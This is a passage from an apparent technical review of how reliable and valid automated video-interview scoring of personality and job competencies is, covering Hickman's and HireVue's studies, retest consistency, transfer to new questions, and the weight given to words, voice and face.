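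IBM told the researchers that the neuroticism scores sometimes did not align with the other scores and that it planned a correction. It declined to share the correlations among its own trait scores, which a buyer would have needed to check whether the scores distinguished one trait from another. Short recordings may explain part of the poor results, since Watson's accuracy levelled off only at about 3,000 words, though it had already reached .21 at 600 words, against a peak of .26. The larger problem was probably the move from tweets to speech.

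Cronje (2025), in *Examining Personality Assessment in Asynchronous Video Interviews (AVIs)*, got better results with a simple program that counts keywords for each HEXACO trait. Its scores for 161 mock interviews correlated .29 with the judgments of 15 trained raters across all six traits combined, with better agreement on some traits than others. Pooling traits can raise the correlation if the program and the raters both tend to score some traits higher than others, such as agreeableness above emotionality. However, the program uses a fixed word list and was not fitted to the raters' scores, so its .29 is more independent evidence than the same correlation from a trained model would be.

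### Hickman's matrix

Models that Hickman and colleagues trained on ratings of mock interviews did much better than Watson at both agreement and separation. The table gives the models' cross-validated results within each sample and, for comparison, figures that Hickman and colleagues took from an earlier study by Van Iddekinge and others, in which human interviewers assessed personality.

| | C1 | D1 | D2 | MV |
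|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interviewer-trained models, sample 1 | .41 | .23 | .16 | .07 |
| Interviewer-trained models, sample 2 | .42 | .23 | .10 | .13 |
| Interviewer-trained models, sample 3 | .38 | .15 | .02 | .13 |
| Interviewer-trained models, average | .40 | .20 | .09 | .11 |
| Self-report-trained models, average | .12 | .04 | −.05 | .09 |
| Human interviewers (Van Iddekinge and others) | .32 | .12 | −.11 | .23 |

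For the interviewer-trained models, the same trait correlated .40 on average across the two methods, while different traits correlated about .20 across methods and about .31 within one method. The scores therefore separate the traits to some extent, and by these indices better than the human interviewers did. That comparison is rough because the earlier study of interviewers looked at narrower facets of personality. The models trained on self-reports barely separated the traits, as would be expected when the same trait correlated only .12 across methods.

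The software separated traits worst in sample 3, although that sample's questions, each aimed at one trait, might be expected to separate them best. Hickman and colleagues calculated D2 from the software's own correlations alone and got .17 in sample 1 and .00 in sample 3. The .00 means that the software's scores for two different traits correlated with each other, on average, as strongly as its score for a trait correlated with the raters' score for the same trait.

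Part of the reason may be that the raters' own scores for different traits were correlated, at .34 on average in sample 3 and .26 in sample 1, so the labels were less distinct to begin with. The models also used the whole interview to score every trait, so the answer about managing a long project counted towards extraversion as well as conscientiousness.

Hickman and colleagues judged the size of the convergence against a single human rater. They borrowed the idea from research on automatic essay scoring, where software is good enough if it agrees with human markers as well as one marker does. Their measure of one rater's consistency, roughly the correlation between two individual raters' marks, averaged .46 in sample 1 and .27 in sample 3. The results vary a great deal by trait:

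| Trait | Sample 1 | Sample 2 | Sample 3 | Average | Against a single rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | .65 | .65 | .65 | .65 | Higher in all three samples |
| Conscientiousness | .41 | .41 | .43 | .42 | About the same |
| Openness | .27 | .37 | .41 | .35 | Somewhat lower in samples 1 and 2, about the same in 3 |
| Agreeableness | .41 | .44 | .17 | .34 | About the same in samples 1 and 2, much lower in 3 |
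| Emotional stability | .32 | .24 | .25 | .27 | Lower |

This comparison is lenient because it sets the software's agreement with a panel's average against one rater's agreement with another, and a panel's average is more reliable than a single rating. If two raters in sample 1 agree at .46, classical test theory implies that one of them would agree at about .58 with the average of three others. The models in that sample averaged .41. The extraversion model passes this stricter test in sample 1, where it reached .65 and a single rater would reach about .62, but not in sample 2, where the raters agreed with each other unusually well and a single rater would reach roughly .7 or more.

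### Fifteen competencies from real applicants

Industry research reports much higher agreement. In *Psychometric Properties of Automated Video Interview Competency Assessments*, Liff, Mondragon and colleagues (2024) built and tested scoring models for 15 competencies. Four of the five authors worked at the vendor HireVue and the fifth at Utah State University. HireVue has a stake in the results, but it also has recordings of real job applicants, which academic researchers seldom get.

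The competencies include adaptability, dependability, problem solving, compassion, negotiation and safety. For each one, the team wrote a five-level scale with examples of behaviour. On the adaptability scale, for example, a novice needs a supervisor to make the necessary changes, and an expert inspires others to embrace them. The team then picked answers from HireVue's database to questions that should bring out the competency. The answers averaged about a minute and three-quarters. Each competency had between 1,386 and 2,829 answers, except communication, which the raters scored on every answer (29,948 in all).

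Thirty paid raters scored the answers. They attended an introductory session of up to two hours, then a session of at least an hour for each competency, in which they rated sample answers and discussed the differences. Each answer had at least two raters, and most had three. The pooled ratings had a reliability of .66.

The raters watched the videos, but the software had only the transcripts. Liff and colleagues left out voice and face, citing group differences and applicants' dislike of having their expressions analysed. The models used the presence of particular words and 768 numbers from RoBERTa, a language model that represents each word in its context. The models combined these predictors by ridge regression, which keeps every predictor but shrinks the weights.

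In cross-validation, the scores correlated .66 with the pooled human ratings on average, from .55 for team orientation to .74 for compassion. By the same calculation as before, one rater would agree with such a panel at about .55, so the models did better than a single trained rater. Learning from thirty raters probably helps because it averages out their individual quirks. Liff and colleagues think their models beat Hickman's partly because their raters judged one answer at a time against described behaviours instead of judging someone's whole personality. They also had several times as much data for each model.

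To test discrimination, Liff and colleagues used another set of applicants, with 48,252 completed assessments from 34 organisations, and correlated the software's competency scores with each other. The correlations averaged about .58. Communication overlapped most with the other competencies, at .74 on average and .83 with composure. For each competency, the researchers then compared the software's agreement with human ratings, which averaged .66, to the overlap with its other scores. Agreement with human ratings was significantly higher for 13 of the 15 competencies. The difference was not significant for negotiation, and the communication score correlated more strongly with the software's other scores than with human ratings of communication.

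The two averages come from different applicants, so the gap between them could partly reflect differences between the samples. The study also lacks half of the matrix because, apart from communication, no applicant in the training data had human ratings on more than one competency. The team chose a separate set of interviews for each. We therefore don't know, for example, how well the software's dependability score correlates with human ratings of adaptability, and without such correlations we can't calculate D1 or method variance. Correlations among machine scores can't replace them, since they combine true overlap between competencies with any overlap added by the scoring method. The nearest available index is D2 for the software alone, .66 − .58 = .08. The same index averaged .09 in Hickman's samples, so this study's much higher agreement with raters didn't bring better separation.

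### Is the overlap a flaw?

Liff and colleagues argue that a fair amount of overlap between competency scores is expected because employers define competencies by working back from what a job needs, which doesn't separate the underlying traits. They call the approach "not first and foremost a construct-pure" one. A conscientious person will tend to do well on dependability, drive for results and following safety rules, so those three scores ought to correlate. Service orientation and developing others both involve attending to other people's needs. The argument is sound but limited, and human interviewers also have difficulty separating competencies. Liff and colleagues cite research in which interviewers' ratings of the same skill in two interviews agreed less than their ratings of different skills did.

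If shared content causes the overlap, competencies with similar content should correlate more than competencies with little in common. The published correlations only partly support this. Service orientation and developing others do correlate highly, at .69. But the three competencies that supposedly share conscientiousness correlate .55, .54 and .47 with each other, slightly below the average of about .56 for all pairs that don't involve communication. Problem solving and compassion, which have no obvious common root, correlate .60. These figures come from different mixes of employers, so small differences between them mean little. Still, the correlations seem to reflect a general quality that runs through all the answers more than similarities between particular skills.

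The way the team built the models would produce such a quality. Every model could use every word in its training set, so the same words can raise several scores at once, as Liff and colleagues acknowledge. Raters scored communication at the same time as the competency in question, so their impression of one could influence their rating of the other. Before building the competency models, the team also tuned RoBERTa to interviews by training it to predict communication ratings, and all 15 models used its output. Liff and colleagues conclude that there is probably a large common method effect. They suggest tuning the language model to one competency at a time and removing the predictors that the models share, though this might lower the agreement with raters. They also call for a full matrix, in which raters who haven't seen the software's scores rate the same applicants on several competencies.

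The overlap matters little if an employer averages the scores and invites the top third, because the average mainly reflects whatever the scores share. Liff and colleagues also averaged the scores before testing them against job performance when an employer had used several competencies. The overlap matters more when a report lists five competencies separately, because they look like five pieces of information. If five scores all correlate .58 with each other, about two-thirds of their total variance lies along a single dimension.

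The list is even less useful to a recruiter who wants to pick out an applicant's strengths and weaknesses. Suppose two competency scores each have a reliability of .70 and correlate .58. The difference between them then has a reliability of (.70 − .58) / (1 − .58), or about .29. If an applicant scores higher on teamwork than on adaptability, most of that difference is likely to be measurement error.

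## Consistency across occasions, questions and settings

An applicant who does the same video interview twice, two weeks apart, will usually get different scores. She may tell a different story, sleep badly the night before or sit further from the microphone. The more scores vary for reasons like these, the less an employer can conclude from a gap of a few points between two people.

### Four kinds of consistency

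Researchers use the word "reliability" for several different checks, and a vendor who quotes a figure should say which check produced it.

- Agreement among raters shows whether people who watch the same recording give it similar marks. It describes the labels that a model learns from.
- Internal consistency shows whether the parts of one test, taken at one sitting, rise and fall together. The usual index is Cronbach's alpha.
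- Test-retest reliability is the correlation between the same people's scores on two occasions.
- Equivalence of alternate models shows whether two models that carry the same trait name, but come from different training data, score people alike.

Agreement among raters can be high despite a good deal of error, because they all see the same answers. If an applicant has a bad day, every rater marks her down and agreement stays high. Liff and colleagues cite an analysis by Huffcutt and others in which agreement was .74 among interviewers on the same panel but .44 among interviewers who each interviewed the applicant separately.

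Internal consistency is a better check for questionnaires than for trained models, because the cues a model uses needn't go together. A model can use both loudness and smiling to estimate extraversion, for example, even though loud people don't always smile much. Hickman and colleagues therefore relied on retesting. Even for questionnaires, retesting seems to be the more informative check. *Test-retest reliability of the HEXACO-100* (Henry, Thielmann and colleagues, 2022) compared 25 narrow scales from a HEXACO questionnaire. Scales with steadier scores over 13 days tended to show closer agreement between self-ratings and an informant's ratings (a rank correlation of .69). Alpha, a measure of internal consistency, was almost unrelated to this agreement (−.07), although it was calculated from the same answers as the retest figures.

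### A repeatable program can give an unreliable score

Suppose half the variance in interview scores comes from lasting differences between people and half comes from the occasion, such as the story someone happened to choose, their mood or the microphone. If the vendor runs the software again on the same files, both sources of variance are unchanged and the two sets of scores correlate perfectly. If everyone records new answers, only the lasting differences carry over, and the correlation is .50.

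A human rater may score the same recording differently when tired. Software removes that source of error, but not the error that comes from people behaving differently on different occasions.

The standard error of measurement expresses reliability as a margin around one person's score. It equals the standard deviation of the scores multiplied by the square root of (1 − reliability). On a scale with a standard deviation of 10, it is 7.1 points at a reliability of .50 and 5.3 points at .72.

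Two applicants face a pass mark of 65. Ana's true score, meaning the average she would get over a great many recordings, is 67, and Ben's is 63. The table shows the results if errors follow a bell curve. The last column covers a whole pool of applicants and gives the share of the top half who would place there again if everyone recorded a second interview.

| Reliability | Standard error | Ana passes | Ben passes | Ben outscores Ana | Top half, in the top half again |
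|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| .50 | 7.1 points | 61% | 39% | 34% | 67% |
| .72 | 5.3 points | 65% | 35% | 30% | 76% |
| .88 | 3.5 points | 72% | 28% | 21% | 84% |

At a reliability of .50, Ana passes and Ben fails only about 37% of the time, and the reverse happens about 15% of the time. No realistic test would separate two people this close to the cutoff very well. Even at .88 (bottom row), which a good personality questionnaire achieves, Ben outscores Ana about one time in five. But at .50 the problem extends well beyond borderline cases, since a third of the people who passed would fail if they repeated the interview.

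Averaging several recordings reduces measurement error. If one recording has reliability *r*, the average of *k* recordings has reliability *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*), as long as their errors are independent. Averaging two recordings that each have a reliability of .50 gives .67, and reaching .88 would take eight. Adding questions to one sitting probably helps less, because the speaker's mood and the microphone affect all the answers.

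### Two interviews two weeks apart

Hickman and colleagues knew of no earlier evidence that scores from automated interviews were reliable, so they asked students to answer the same six mock interview questions twice in a laboratory. The 99 students with usable recordings did the two interviews an average of 15.6 days apart (median 11, maximum 93). The researchers scored both interviews with models they had trained on their three other samples.

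For models trained on interviewers' ratings, the correlation between scores on the two occasions averaged .50. With 99 people, a correlation of .50 has a 95% confidence interval from about .34 to .63.

They also calculated a stricter figure, the generalized coefficient of equivalence and stability (GCES). It is the correlation between one model's scores from the first interview and another model's scores from the second, so it reflects error from the choice of training data as well as from the occasion. The table shows results averaged over the three training samples.

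| Trait | Interviewer-trained: same model twice | Interviewer-trained: different models (GCES) | Self-report-trained: same model twice | Self-report-trained: different models (GCES) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | .70 | .66 | .34 | .02 |
| Conscientiousness | .65 | .53 | .30 | .09 |
| Openness | .52 | .31 | .32 | −.03 |
| Agreeableness | .43 | .19 | .56 | .04 |
| Emotional stability | .23 | .05 | .76 | .29 |

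Switching to a model trained on other people answering other questions hardly changes how applicants rank on extraversion. For emotional stability, scores from models trained on interviewers' ratings are barely consistent over two weeks, and switching models removes the remaining consistency. An applicant's emotional stability score would then depend mostly on the day of the interview and on which training sample the vendor collected.

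High retest reliability doesn't show that a model measures the intended trait. The models trained on self-reports had an average retest reliability of .46, against .50 for those trained on interviewer ratings, and two reached .85, close to that of a questionnaire. One of those two was an agreeableness model, yet scores from different agreeableness models trained on self-reports were almost unrelated (.04). The models evidently relied on different stable features of how people talk or look, and there is little sign that these features reflected agreeableness. A model that relied heavily on vocal pitch, for example, would give stable scores whether or not pitch reflected agreeableness, since a person's voice changes little in two weeks.

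Consistency also depends on the choice of features. An earlier version of the study described words only by dictionary category and left out counts of single words and phrases. Its interviewer-trained models were more consistent across interviews, at .56 to .63. Hickman and colleagues suspect that single words vary more because people talk about different events in the second interview. Someone who describes a group project in one interview and a summer job in the next will use different nouns but perhaps a similar share of positive words.

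### Applicants who came back

Liff and colleagues had a much larger retest sample of people in HireVue's records who had applied more than once. Some had failed to get a job and tried again, while others had applied for a different job with the same employer or another one. Across 181,745 pairs of scores, scores on the same competency correlated .72 on average between the two occasions. The gap between occasions averaged about 43 days, but the median was one to two weeks, depending on the competency.

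| Competency | Retest correlation | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Communication | .82 | 37,135 |
| Drive for results | .80 | 3,773 |
| Adaptability | .74 | 12,895 |
| Problem solving | .69 | 15,082 |
| Team orientation | .68 | 35,548 |
| Dependability | .65 | 38,491 |
| Coordination of people and resources | .57 | 442 |
| Safety and compliance | .51 | 393 |

Communication raises the average. The software scored it on every answer, about five per interview, but scored the other competencies only on the questions aimed at them. Without communication, the average weighted by sample size is about .68. The result for communication also supports the suspicion that extra answers in one sitting add less reliability than the formula predicts. If one answer had a reliability of .68 and the errors were independent, five answers would reach about .91, well above the .82 for communication.

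The .72 may understate or overstate the reliability. People who did well and got the job had less reason to apply again, so the sample probably contains too few high scorers, and a narrower spread of scores lowers a correlation. Applicants for a different job may also have answered different questions, which would make this a harder test of consistency than Hickman's.

On the other hand, the sample mixes jobs and employers. If applicants for professional roles generally outscore applicants for entry-level ones, and people reapply for similar roles, the difference between the groups raises the correlation but doesn't help an employer compare people applying for the same job. Suppose the standard deviation of scores within one job's applicant pool is 80% of that in the mixed sample, with the same amount of error. The reliability within that pool would be 1 − .28/.64, or about .56. People who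 reapply may also tell the same rehearsed story each time, which could raise the correlation further.

A retest correlation also doesn't reflect any change that affects everyone equally. If every applicant's score rose by five points with practice, the correlation would be perfect, but some applicants could fail a fixed pass mark on their first attempt and pass on their second. Liff and colleagues don't report how average scores changed between attempts, which an employer would need to know before deciding who may retake the interview.

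HireVue's competency scores were more consistent than Hickman's personality scores, probably in part for the same reasons that they agreed better with raters. The heavy overlap among the competency scores may also have helped. A general quality such as fluency would show in every interview and could keep all the scores consistent, even if none of them measured its own competency well.

### Fair comparisons need equal intervals

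Test-retest reliability falls as the interval between tests grows, because people change. Henry and colleagues recommend an interval of about two weeks for personality questionnaires, which gives people time to forget their answers but not to change much. Comparisons of reliability between software, human interviewers and questionnaires therefore need to account for the interval.

| Measure | Interval | Retest correlation | People |
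|---|---|---|---|
| HEXACO questionnaire, 100 items | 13 days | .88 (median of six traits) | 416 |
| HEXACO questionnaire, 200 items | 7 months | .85 (average) | 188 |
| HEXACO questionnaire, 100 items, three traits | 2 years | .74 to .80 | 214 |
| Big Five questionnaire | 6 years | .63 to .83 | not stated |
| Interviewer-trained personality models | 16 days on average | .50 | 99 |
| HireVue competency models | about 43 days on average | .72 | 181,745 pairs of scores |
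| Human interviewers | 1 year | .26 to .35 | 2,060 |

Questionnaires give steadier scores than the software at any interval. On average, Hickman's models gave less steady scores after two weeks than a Big Five questionnaire gives after six years. Part of the reason is that a questionnaire always asks the same questions with the same answer options, whereas an interview lets people say anything. The gap is smaller for extraversion, the best-measured trait, where the models reached .70 and Henry and colleagues found .92 for the questionnaire.

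Koutsoumpis and colleagues retested their models over seven months and describe the scores as "somewhat stable" but below the standard that personnel selection requires. The passage of time doesn't explain the shortfall, because a questionnaire at the same interval had a retest reliability of .85, and another study with a shorter HEXACO form and only 31 people found .81. *Can Large Language Models Assess Personality from Asynchronous Video Interviews* (2024) also found insufficient retest reliability in general-purpose language models.

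Human interviews have lower retest correlations than automated scoring, but the figures are not directly comparable. Hickman and colleagues cite a study by Schleicher and others of 2,060 people who were interviewed twice, a year apart. The correlations were .30 for interviews about past behaviour, .35 for interviews with hypothetical situations and .26 for interviews about experience and interests. Some of that instability is real change, because people can gain experience or prepare better over a year. A different interviewer may also have judged the second interview, while the software's retest used the same model. The GCES figures are a closer comparison because they also change the judge. For Hickman's interviewer-trained models they average .35 across the five traits, which matches the best human figure, but over two weeks instead of a year. A fair test would have both software and human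 interviewers score the same people in two interviews a fixed time apart, and no study here has done this.

### New questions

Employers who buy a scoring model often want to ask their own questions, and some vendors allow it. The Standards call for new validity evidence after a major change to a test, including new questions. There is good reason to expect a model to score answers to new questions less accurately. For example, a model trained on answers about leadership may learn that the word "captain" signals extraversion, which won't help it score answers about spreadsheets.

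Hickman and colleagues tested each model on the other samples, where different people had answered different questions. For models trained on interviewers' ratings, average agreement with such ratings fell only slightly, from .40 within a sample to .37 in the others.

| Models trained on | Agreement within the sample | Agreement in the other samples |
|---|---|---|
| Sample 1 (online workers, open-ended topics) | .41 | .34 |
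| Sample 2 (students, leadership and teamwork) | .42 | .41 |
| Sample 3 (students, one question per trait) | .38 | .36 |

The models trained on self-reports showed little agreement to begin with, and in the other samples agreement stayed under .10 for each set of models. Hickman and colleagues then stopped testing them.

The averages hide differences between traits. Agreement on extraversion hardly changed (.64 in the other samples). For the models trained on the second sample, agreement on conscientiousness rose from .41 to .52, but agreement on agreeableness fell from .44 to .28. Agreement on emotional stability fell from .32 to .18 for the first sample's models, and agreement on openness fell from .41 to .27 for the third sample's. The traits that transferred worst are mostly those that strangers find hard to judge.

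The scores also still distinguished between traits nearly as well as before, though the distinction was weak to begin with. The gap between agreement on the same trait and agreement on different traits (D1) fell from .20 to .17. For the third sample's models, however, scores for different traits now correlated with each other slightly more than scores correlated with raters' judgments of the same trait.

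This is fairly encouraging, and changing the people along with the questions made the test harder. But it covers a limited range. All three sets of questions invited people to talk about themselves and their experiences, and two of the samples were students at the same university. All the raters used the same ten-item scale after similar training. Asking applicants for airline jobs how they would calm an angry passenger is further from the training data than anything in the study.

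Liff and colleagues built their models to work across jobs, using an average of about seven questions for each competency. Their reported agreement of .66 comes from cross-validation that divided the answers, rather than the questions, between training and test sets. With so few questions, nearly every test answer would have been a reply to a question that was also in the training data. The .66 therefore shows that the models work for new applicants, but not that they work for new questions.

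Hickman's trained models, which combined words, voice and picture, did transfer beyond their original questions, at least for the more visible traits. Shan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Protocol Personality Assessment with LLMs*, are therefore too pessimistic when they say that such models are tied to the questions they were trained on. They are more convincing when they say that the same behaviour can mean different things under different questions. A story about organising a team project could count as evidence of extraversion in one interview and of conscientiousness in another.

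To score applicants who answer a new set of questions, Shan and colleagues reuse interviews that people have already rated. Software rewrites each old interview to fit the new questions, then picks a group with varied personality ratings from those most similar to the new applicant's. Three language models score the applicant using these examples and their human ratings, and the system averages the three scores. Shan and colleagues tested the method in both directions between AVI-Personality and another interview dataset, with 644 people in one direction and 677 in the other. The average squared error was 43.8% and 17.0% lower than with the best method that used no rated examples.

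Those percentages don't measure how much better the system ranks people. As with the error-based R², a model can improve by correcting the overall level of its scores without changing the order of applicants. An employer who picks the top third needs the ranking, so a correlation would be more useful.

### From practice interviews to real applications

Most of the personality research uses volunteers who aren't competing for a job. Real applicants have reasons to prepare, exaggerate and hide their weaknesses, so a model that works on volunteers could be less accurate on them. Some volunteers do take the exercise seriously. The students in Hickman's study often prepared at length, and some re-recorded their answers three times or more, although they weren't competing with anyone.

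Watson Personality Insights performed poorly when Hickman, Tay and Woo moved it from tweets to spoken interviews, which was an early warning about changes of setting. Moving from volunteers to applicants is a smaller change, because both groups answer interview questions aloud.

Stevenor, Hickman and colleagues (2024), in *Validity evidence for personality scores from algorithms trained on low-stakes verbal data*, trained models on the words and interviewer ratings from low-stakes interviews, then used them to score 107 people in high-stakes interviews. The scores were more closely related to the interviewers' ratings than to ratings by the applicants themselves or their references. The scores and the interviewers' ratings also had similar relationships with the applicants' interview behaviour, biographical details and perceived hireability.

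The models therefore still predicted interviewers' impressions in real hiring. Their scores were closer to the ratings of someone who had only seen the interview than to those of references, who know the applicant. This matters for the argument that observers' ratings deserve trust because colleagues' ratings predict job performance, since colleagues also know the person they rate.

The scores' weaknesses also transferred. Except for emotional stability, the scores correlated strongly with how many words the applicant spoke, and they separated the traits poorly. The interviewers' ratings, the self-reports and the references' ratings also separated the traits poorly. A sample of 107 is too small to estimate precisely how much accuracy is lost when the stakes change, since a correlation of .40 in a group that size has a 95% confidence interval from about .23 to .55.

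In a second study, Stevenor and colleagues compared scores with supervisors' later ratings of job performance for 25 people. The relationships were weak to moderate and not statistically significant, but the sample was too small to show much either way. With 25 people, a correlation of .30 would have a 95% confidence interval of −.11 to .62.

HireVue avoided the problem by training on real applicants, and its retest figures also come from real applicants. An employer who uses a model trained on volunteers has much less evidence of how consistent its scores will be for applicants.

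### Other languages and countries

There is almost no evidence on whether these inferences transfer between countries and languages. Hickman's students and HireVue's applicants were in the United States, and AVI-Personality's participants are native English speakers living there, 467 of the 646 of them White. Liff and colleagues leave other countries, languages and cultures to future research. They suggest using language models that represent sentences from different languages in a common form, but say this approach still needs considerable study.

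A model trained in one country would need more than translation to work in another. In all three of Hickman's samples, the conscientiousness models gave higher scores to people who used a larger share of words longer than six letters. German compound nouns are written as single words, so German speakers would use more long words regardless of how conscientious they are. A developer could correct for the higher average, but long words might also relate differently to raters' judgments. Standards for a good answer may vary between countries too. Where modesty is the norm, an applicant who credits her team might impress local interviewers but score lower on a model trained on American interviewers' ratings.

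Questionnaires have better evidence of consistency across countries. Henry and colleagues gave their English questionnaire to people born in 50 countries, fewer than a quarter of whom were native speakers. The median retest correlation was .88, although native speakers answered a little more consistently. Researchers have also checked the HEXACO scales in various countries and translations. A vendor selling interview scoring in a new country would have to collect local recordings, have local raters score them, and repeat the retest there.

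## Which cues drive the score: words, voice, face and background

Some of the cues a model learns from raters' labels plausibly express the trait. For example, someone who often mentions colleagues she has helped may well be agreeable. But a good microphone or a tidy room can also correlate with the labels, because raters react to those too. The Standards warn about this kind of influence on scores, which they call construct-irrelevant variance.

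Whether a cue is irrelevant depends on the construct. A loud voice is part of what people mean by extraversion, and a clear voice is part of communicating well. Neither has much to do with keeping promises, so a conscientiousness score should not rise with loudness.

Two of the Standards' five sources of evidence, test content and response processes, bear directly on which cues drive the score. Examining a trained model's features and weights is the closest equivalent to reading a questionnaire's items. The most direct check on response processes is to change one thing in a recording and score it again.

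### What Hickman's models gave weight to

Hickman and colleagues published a content check of this kind for their interviewer-trained models. For each model, they added up the weights on words, on voice and on face, and divided each sum by the total. The table averages these shares over the three samples and lists, for each trait, the cues that appeared in all three models.

| Trait | Words | Voice and face | Cues that raised the score in all three samples |
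|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 34% | 66% | More words, a louder voice, faster speech, more variation in smiling |
| Conscientiousness | 54% | 46% | More words, longer words, fewer words of assent such as "yes" and "OK" |
| Emotional stability | 80% | 20% | Less of one mouth movement (lips stretched and parted) |
| Openness | 87% | 13% | Phrases containing "love" or "one" |
| Agreeableness | 87% | 13% | "Love", phrases about helping, a less hoarse voice |

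The face got 28% of the weight for extraversion and only 9% for conscientiousness.

Hickman and colleagues think the shared cues look relevant to their traits, and many do. Phrases about helping fit agreeableness, and the word stem "creativ" had the largest weight in one of the openness models. It is harder to justify the word "one" as a sign of openness. People can also easily find reasons for a link after seeing it. If the models had linked short words to conscientiousness, someone could have argued that careful people speak plainly. A stricter check would be to give psychologists the lists of cues without the trait names and ask them to match each list to a trait.

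The percentages are also easy to misread, because a group of features can have most of the weight but account for little of the variation in scores. Suppose a model adds 0.30 × loudness to 0.01 × the count of each of 60 words, with all features standardised and uncorrelated. The words have two-thirds of the weight (0.60 out of 0.90), so a vendor could truthfully say that the model gives most of its weight to words. But each feature contributes variance equal to the square of its weight, which comes to 60 × 0.0001 = 0.006 for the words and 0.09 for loudness. Loudness would therefore account for about 94% of the variance in applicants' scores. Such a model is plausible because Hickman's models could use every word and two-word phrase that occurred in at least 2% of the interviews.

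Each cue's share of the weight also changes a lot between samples. Words had 17.5% in the first sample's extraversion model and 60% in the third's, yet both models' scores agreed equally well with raters' (.65). Apparently, several mixtures of cues can produce the same impression of extraversion, and which one a model uses depends on its training data. A buyer can therefore learn little about the next version of a model from a vendor's figure for the current one.

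Hickman and colleagues note that some vendors responded to worries about facial analysis by saying that their scores depended mostly on what people say, but that these vendors had at times made conflicting statements about this.

If a model gives no weight to the picture, the lighting can't change its scores. A small weight doesn't guarantee this, because an unusual recording can have an extreme value on a feature that barely affects the scores of other recordings.

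### Words alone against words, voice and face

For a buyer, it is more useful to know how much accuracy the voice and face add. Zhang and colleagues compared 27 methods on AVI-Personality, their dataset of simulated job interviews. They measured each method's average squared error against trained observers' ratings on a five-point scale (lower is better).

| Input | Lowest average error |
|---|---|
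| Words, voice and face | .123 |
| Words only | .125 |
| Face only | .161 |
| Voice only | .190 |

Adding voice and face to the best text method's input would therefore seem to help very little, since the gap is under 2%. Results vary somewhat by trait. The best extraversion result came from a method that used all three inputs (.111, against .149 for the best text method), while the text methods did clearly better on agreeableness and honesty-humility. This fits Hickman's finding that extraversion is the trait for which voice and face matter. But the test set had only 130 people, and the methods differ in much more than their inputs.

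The face-only result is probably weaker than it looks. Hu, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *EMMR*, report the same trait-by-trait errors for the same model, but its scores had an average correlation of only .02 with the human ratings. A model can get a low squared error by giving everyone a score near the middle, where most ratings are, but those scores would be useless for choosing between applicants.

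Comparisons within one system are cleaner, because the rest of the method stays the same. *Traits Run Deep* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes the system that won the personality track of a 2025 competition on these interviews. On the validation set, the text-only version had an average error of .107, and adding voice and face reduced it to .100, or by about 6%. Prompting the language model with a description of the trait had already reduced the text-only error by about 18%, roughly three times as much as adding voice and face did. When the team simply joined the text, voice and face features together, the error doubled to .207.

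The prompts in Li and colleagues' system also contained each person's gender, age, education and work experience, to help the language model interpret the answer. This may well improve agreement with raters, but it also means that two people who gave the same answer word for word could get different scores because one was older. That difference would be construct-irrelevant variance introduced by the system's design.

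Other researchers make a stronger case for the face. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Multimodal Personality Recognition via Facial Action Unit-Text Semantic Fusion*, note that applicants in formal interviews hold their faces fairly still. Their software therefore finds the moments with the most facial movement, about four per answer, and measures the facial muscles over seven frames around each one. A language model describes these measurements in writing, and a second model scores the description together with the transcript.

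The descriptions lowered the average error from .157 to .140. The error fell most for conscientiousness (.163 to .108) but rose for agreeableness (.139 to .160). Using nine frames per moment instead of seven, however, doubled the conscientiousness error to .220, well above the error with no facial information. Two extra frames shouldn't matter that much if the descriptions captured something stable about how conscientious people behave.

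Hu and colleagues got larger gains by having models describe the emotions in a person's face and voice before scoring the answer. Average error on AVI-Personality rose from .150 to .217 without the picture, .296 without the sound and .569 without the transcript. These results don't show how well a good text-only system would do, because a system designed around several inputs usually gets worse when it loses one. In the AVI-Personality benchmark, the best text-only method had a lower error than Hu's complete system (.125 against .139), although only the text-only method had been trained on these interviews.

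Voice and face seem to help most when the model is poor at interpreting the words. They probably add some real information about extraversion. For the other traits the gains are small or unstable, and they are measured as agreement with people who watched the video.

### Questions that bring out the trait

The interview questions probably matter more than the camera. According to trait activation theory, which the organisational psychologists Robert Tett and Dawn Burnett set out in 2003, a trait is a tendency to respond in a certain way to certain situations, and it shows only in those situations. Two people may behave identically at their desks, but when a new team forms, one introduces himself to everybody and the other waits to be approached. An interviewer who wants to learn about extraversion should therefore ask about joining a new team.

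In AVI-Personality, observers rated people once from their answers to the two generic questions and once from their answers to the four targeted ones, so the two sets of ratings can be compared directly. Zhang and colleagues report how closely the raters agreed in each case.

| Trait | Rater agreement, generic questions | Rater agreement, targeted questions |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty-humility | .53 | .65 |
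| Agreeableness | .64 | .69 |
| Conscientiousness | .71 | .75 |
| Extraversion | .76 | .82 |

Agreement improved most for honesty-humility, which people have little chance to show when answering a generic question. Extraversion had the highest agreement under both kinds of question. Agreement with self-reports also rose for most of the targeted traits, though only from .38 to .42 for extraversion.

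Koutsoumpis and colleagues found that software also benefits from relevant questions. Hu and colleagues tested one system on two sets of interviews. Its scores correlated .83 with observers' extraversion ratings where people had answered four questions aimed at the trait, but only .35 where they had answered one. The two sets differ in other ways, so the number of questions may not explain the whole gap. *Automating Personality-Based Employment Interviews*, a study of a chatbot interviewer, adds that short answers without much context limit scoring accuracy, and recommends getting people to give detailed, trait-relevant responses.

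Targeted questions activated traits better, but the personality ratings based on them didn't predict recruiters' judgments any better. Those ratings explained 17.7% to 26.6% of the variance in recruiters' judgments of the same candidates, compared with 18.1% to 27.1% for ratings from generic questions. The generic ratings covered six traits and the targeted ones four, which may have offset an advantage of the targeted questions. Still, targeted questions add little for an employer who only wants to predict what a recruiter would think, though they are worth using for someone who wants to interpret the score as a measure of a trait.

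Targeted questions do make it easier for applicants to guess which answer the employer would like, as with the one about a disorganised workspace.

### The dispute over reading faces

The best-known criticism of facial analysis is about emotion. A 2019 review by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues concluded that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but that the link varies too much between situations, cultures and individuals for anyone to infer an emotion reliably from a face alone. A scowling person may be angry or just concentrating.

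Job interviews are a particularly bad setting for inferring feelings from facial movements because, as Hickman and colleagues point out, people feel stressed and work hard to look calm. Scoring personality also requires inferring a lasting trait from the feeling. Suppose a measure of facial tension correlates .40 with how anxious someone feels during the interview, and that feeling correlates .30 with their general emotional stability. If facial tension is related to the trait only through that feeling, the two will correlate only .12.

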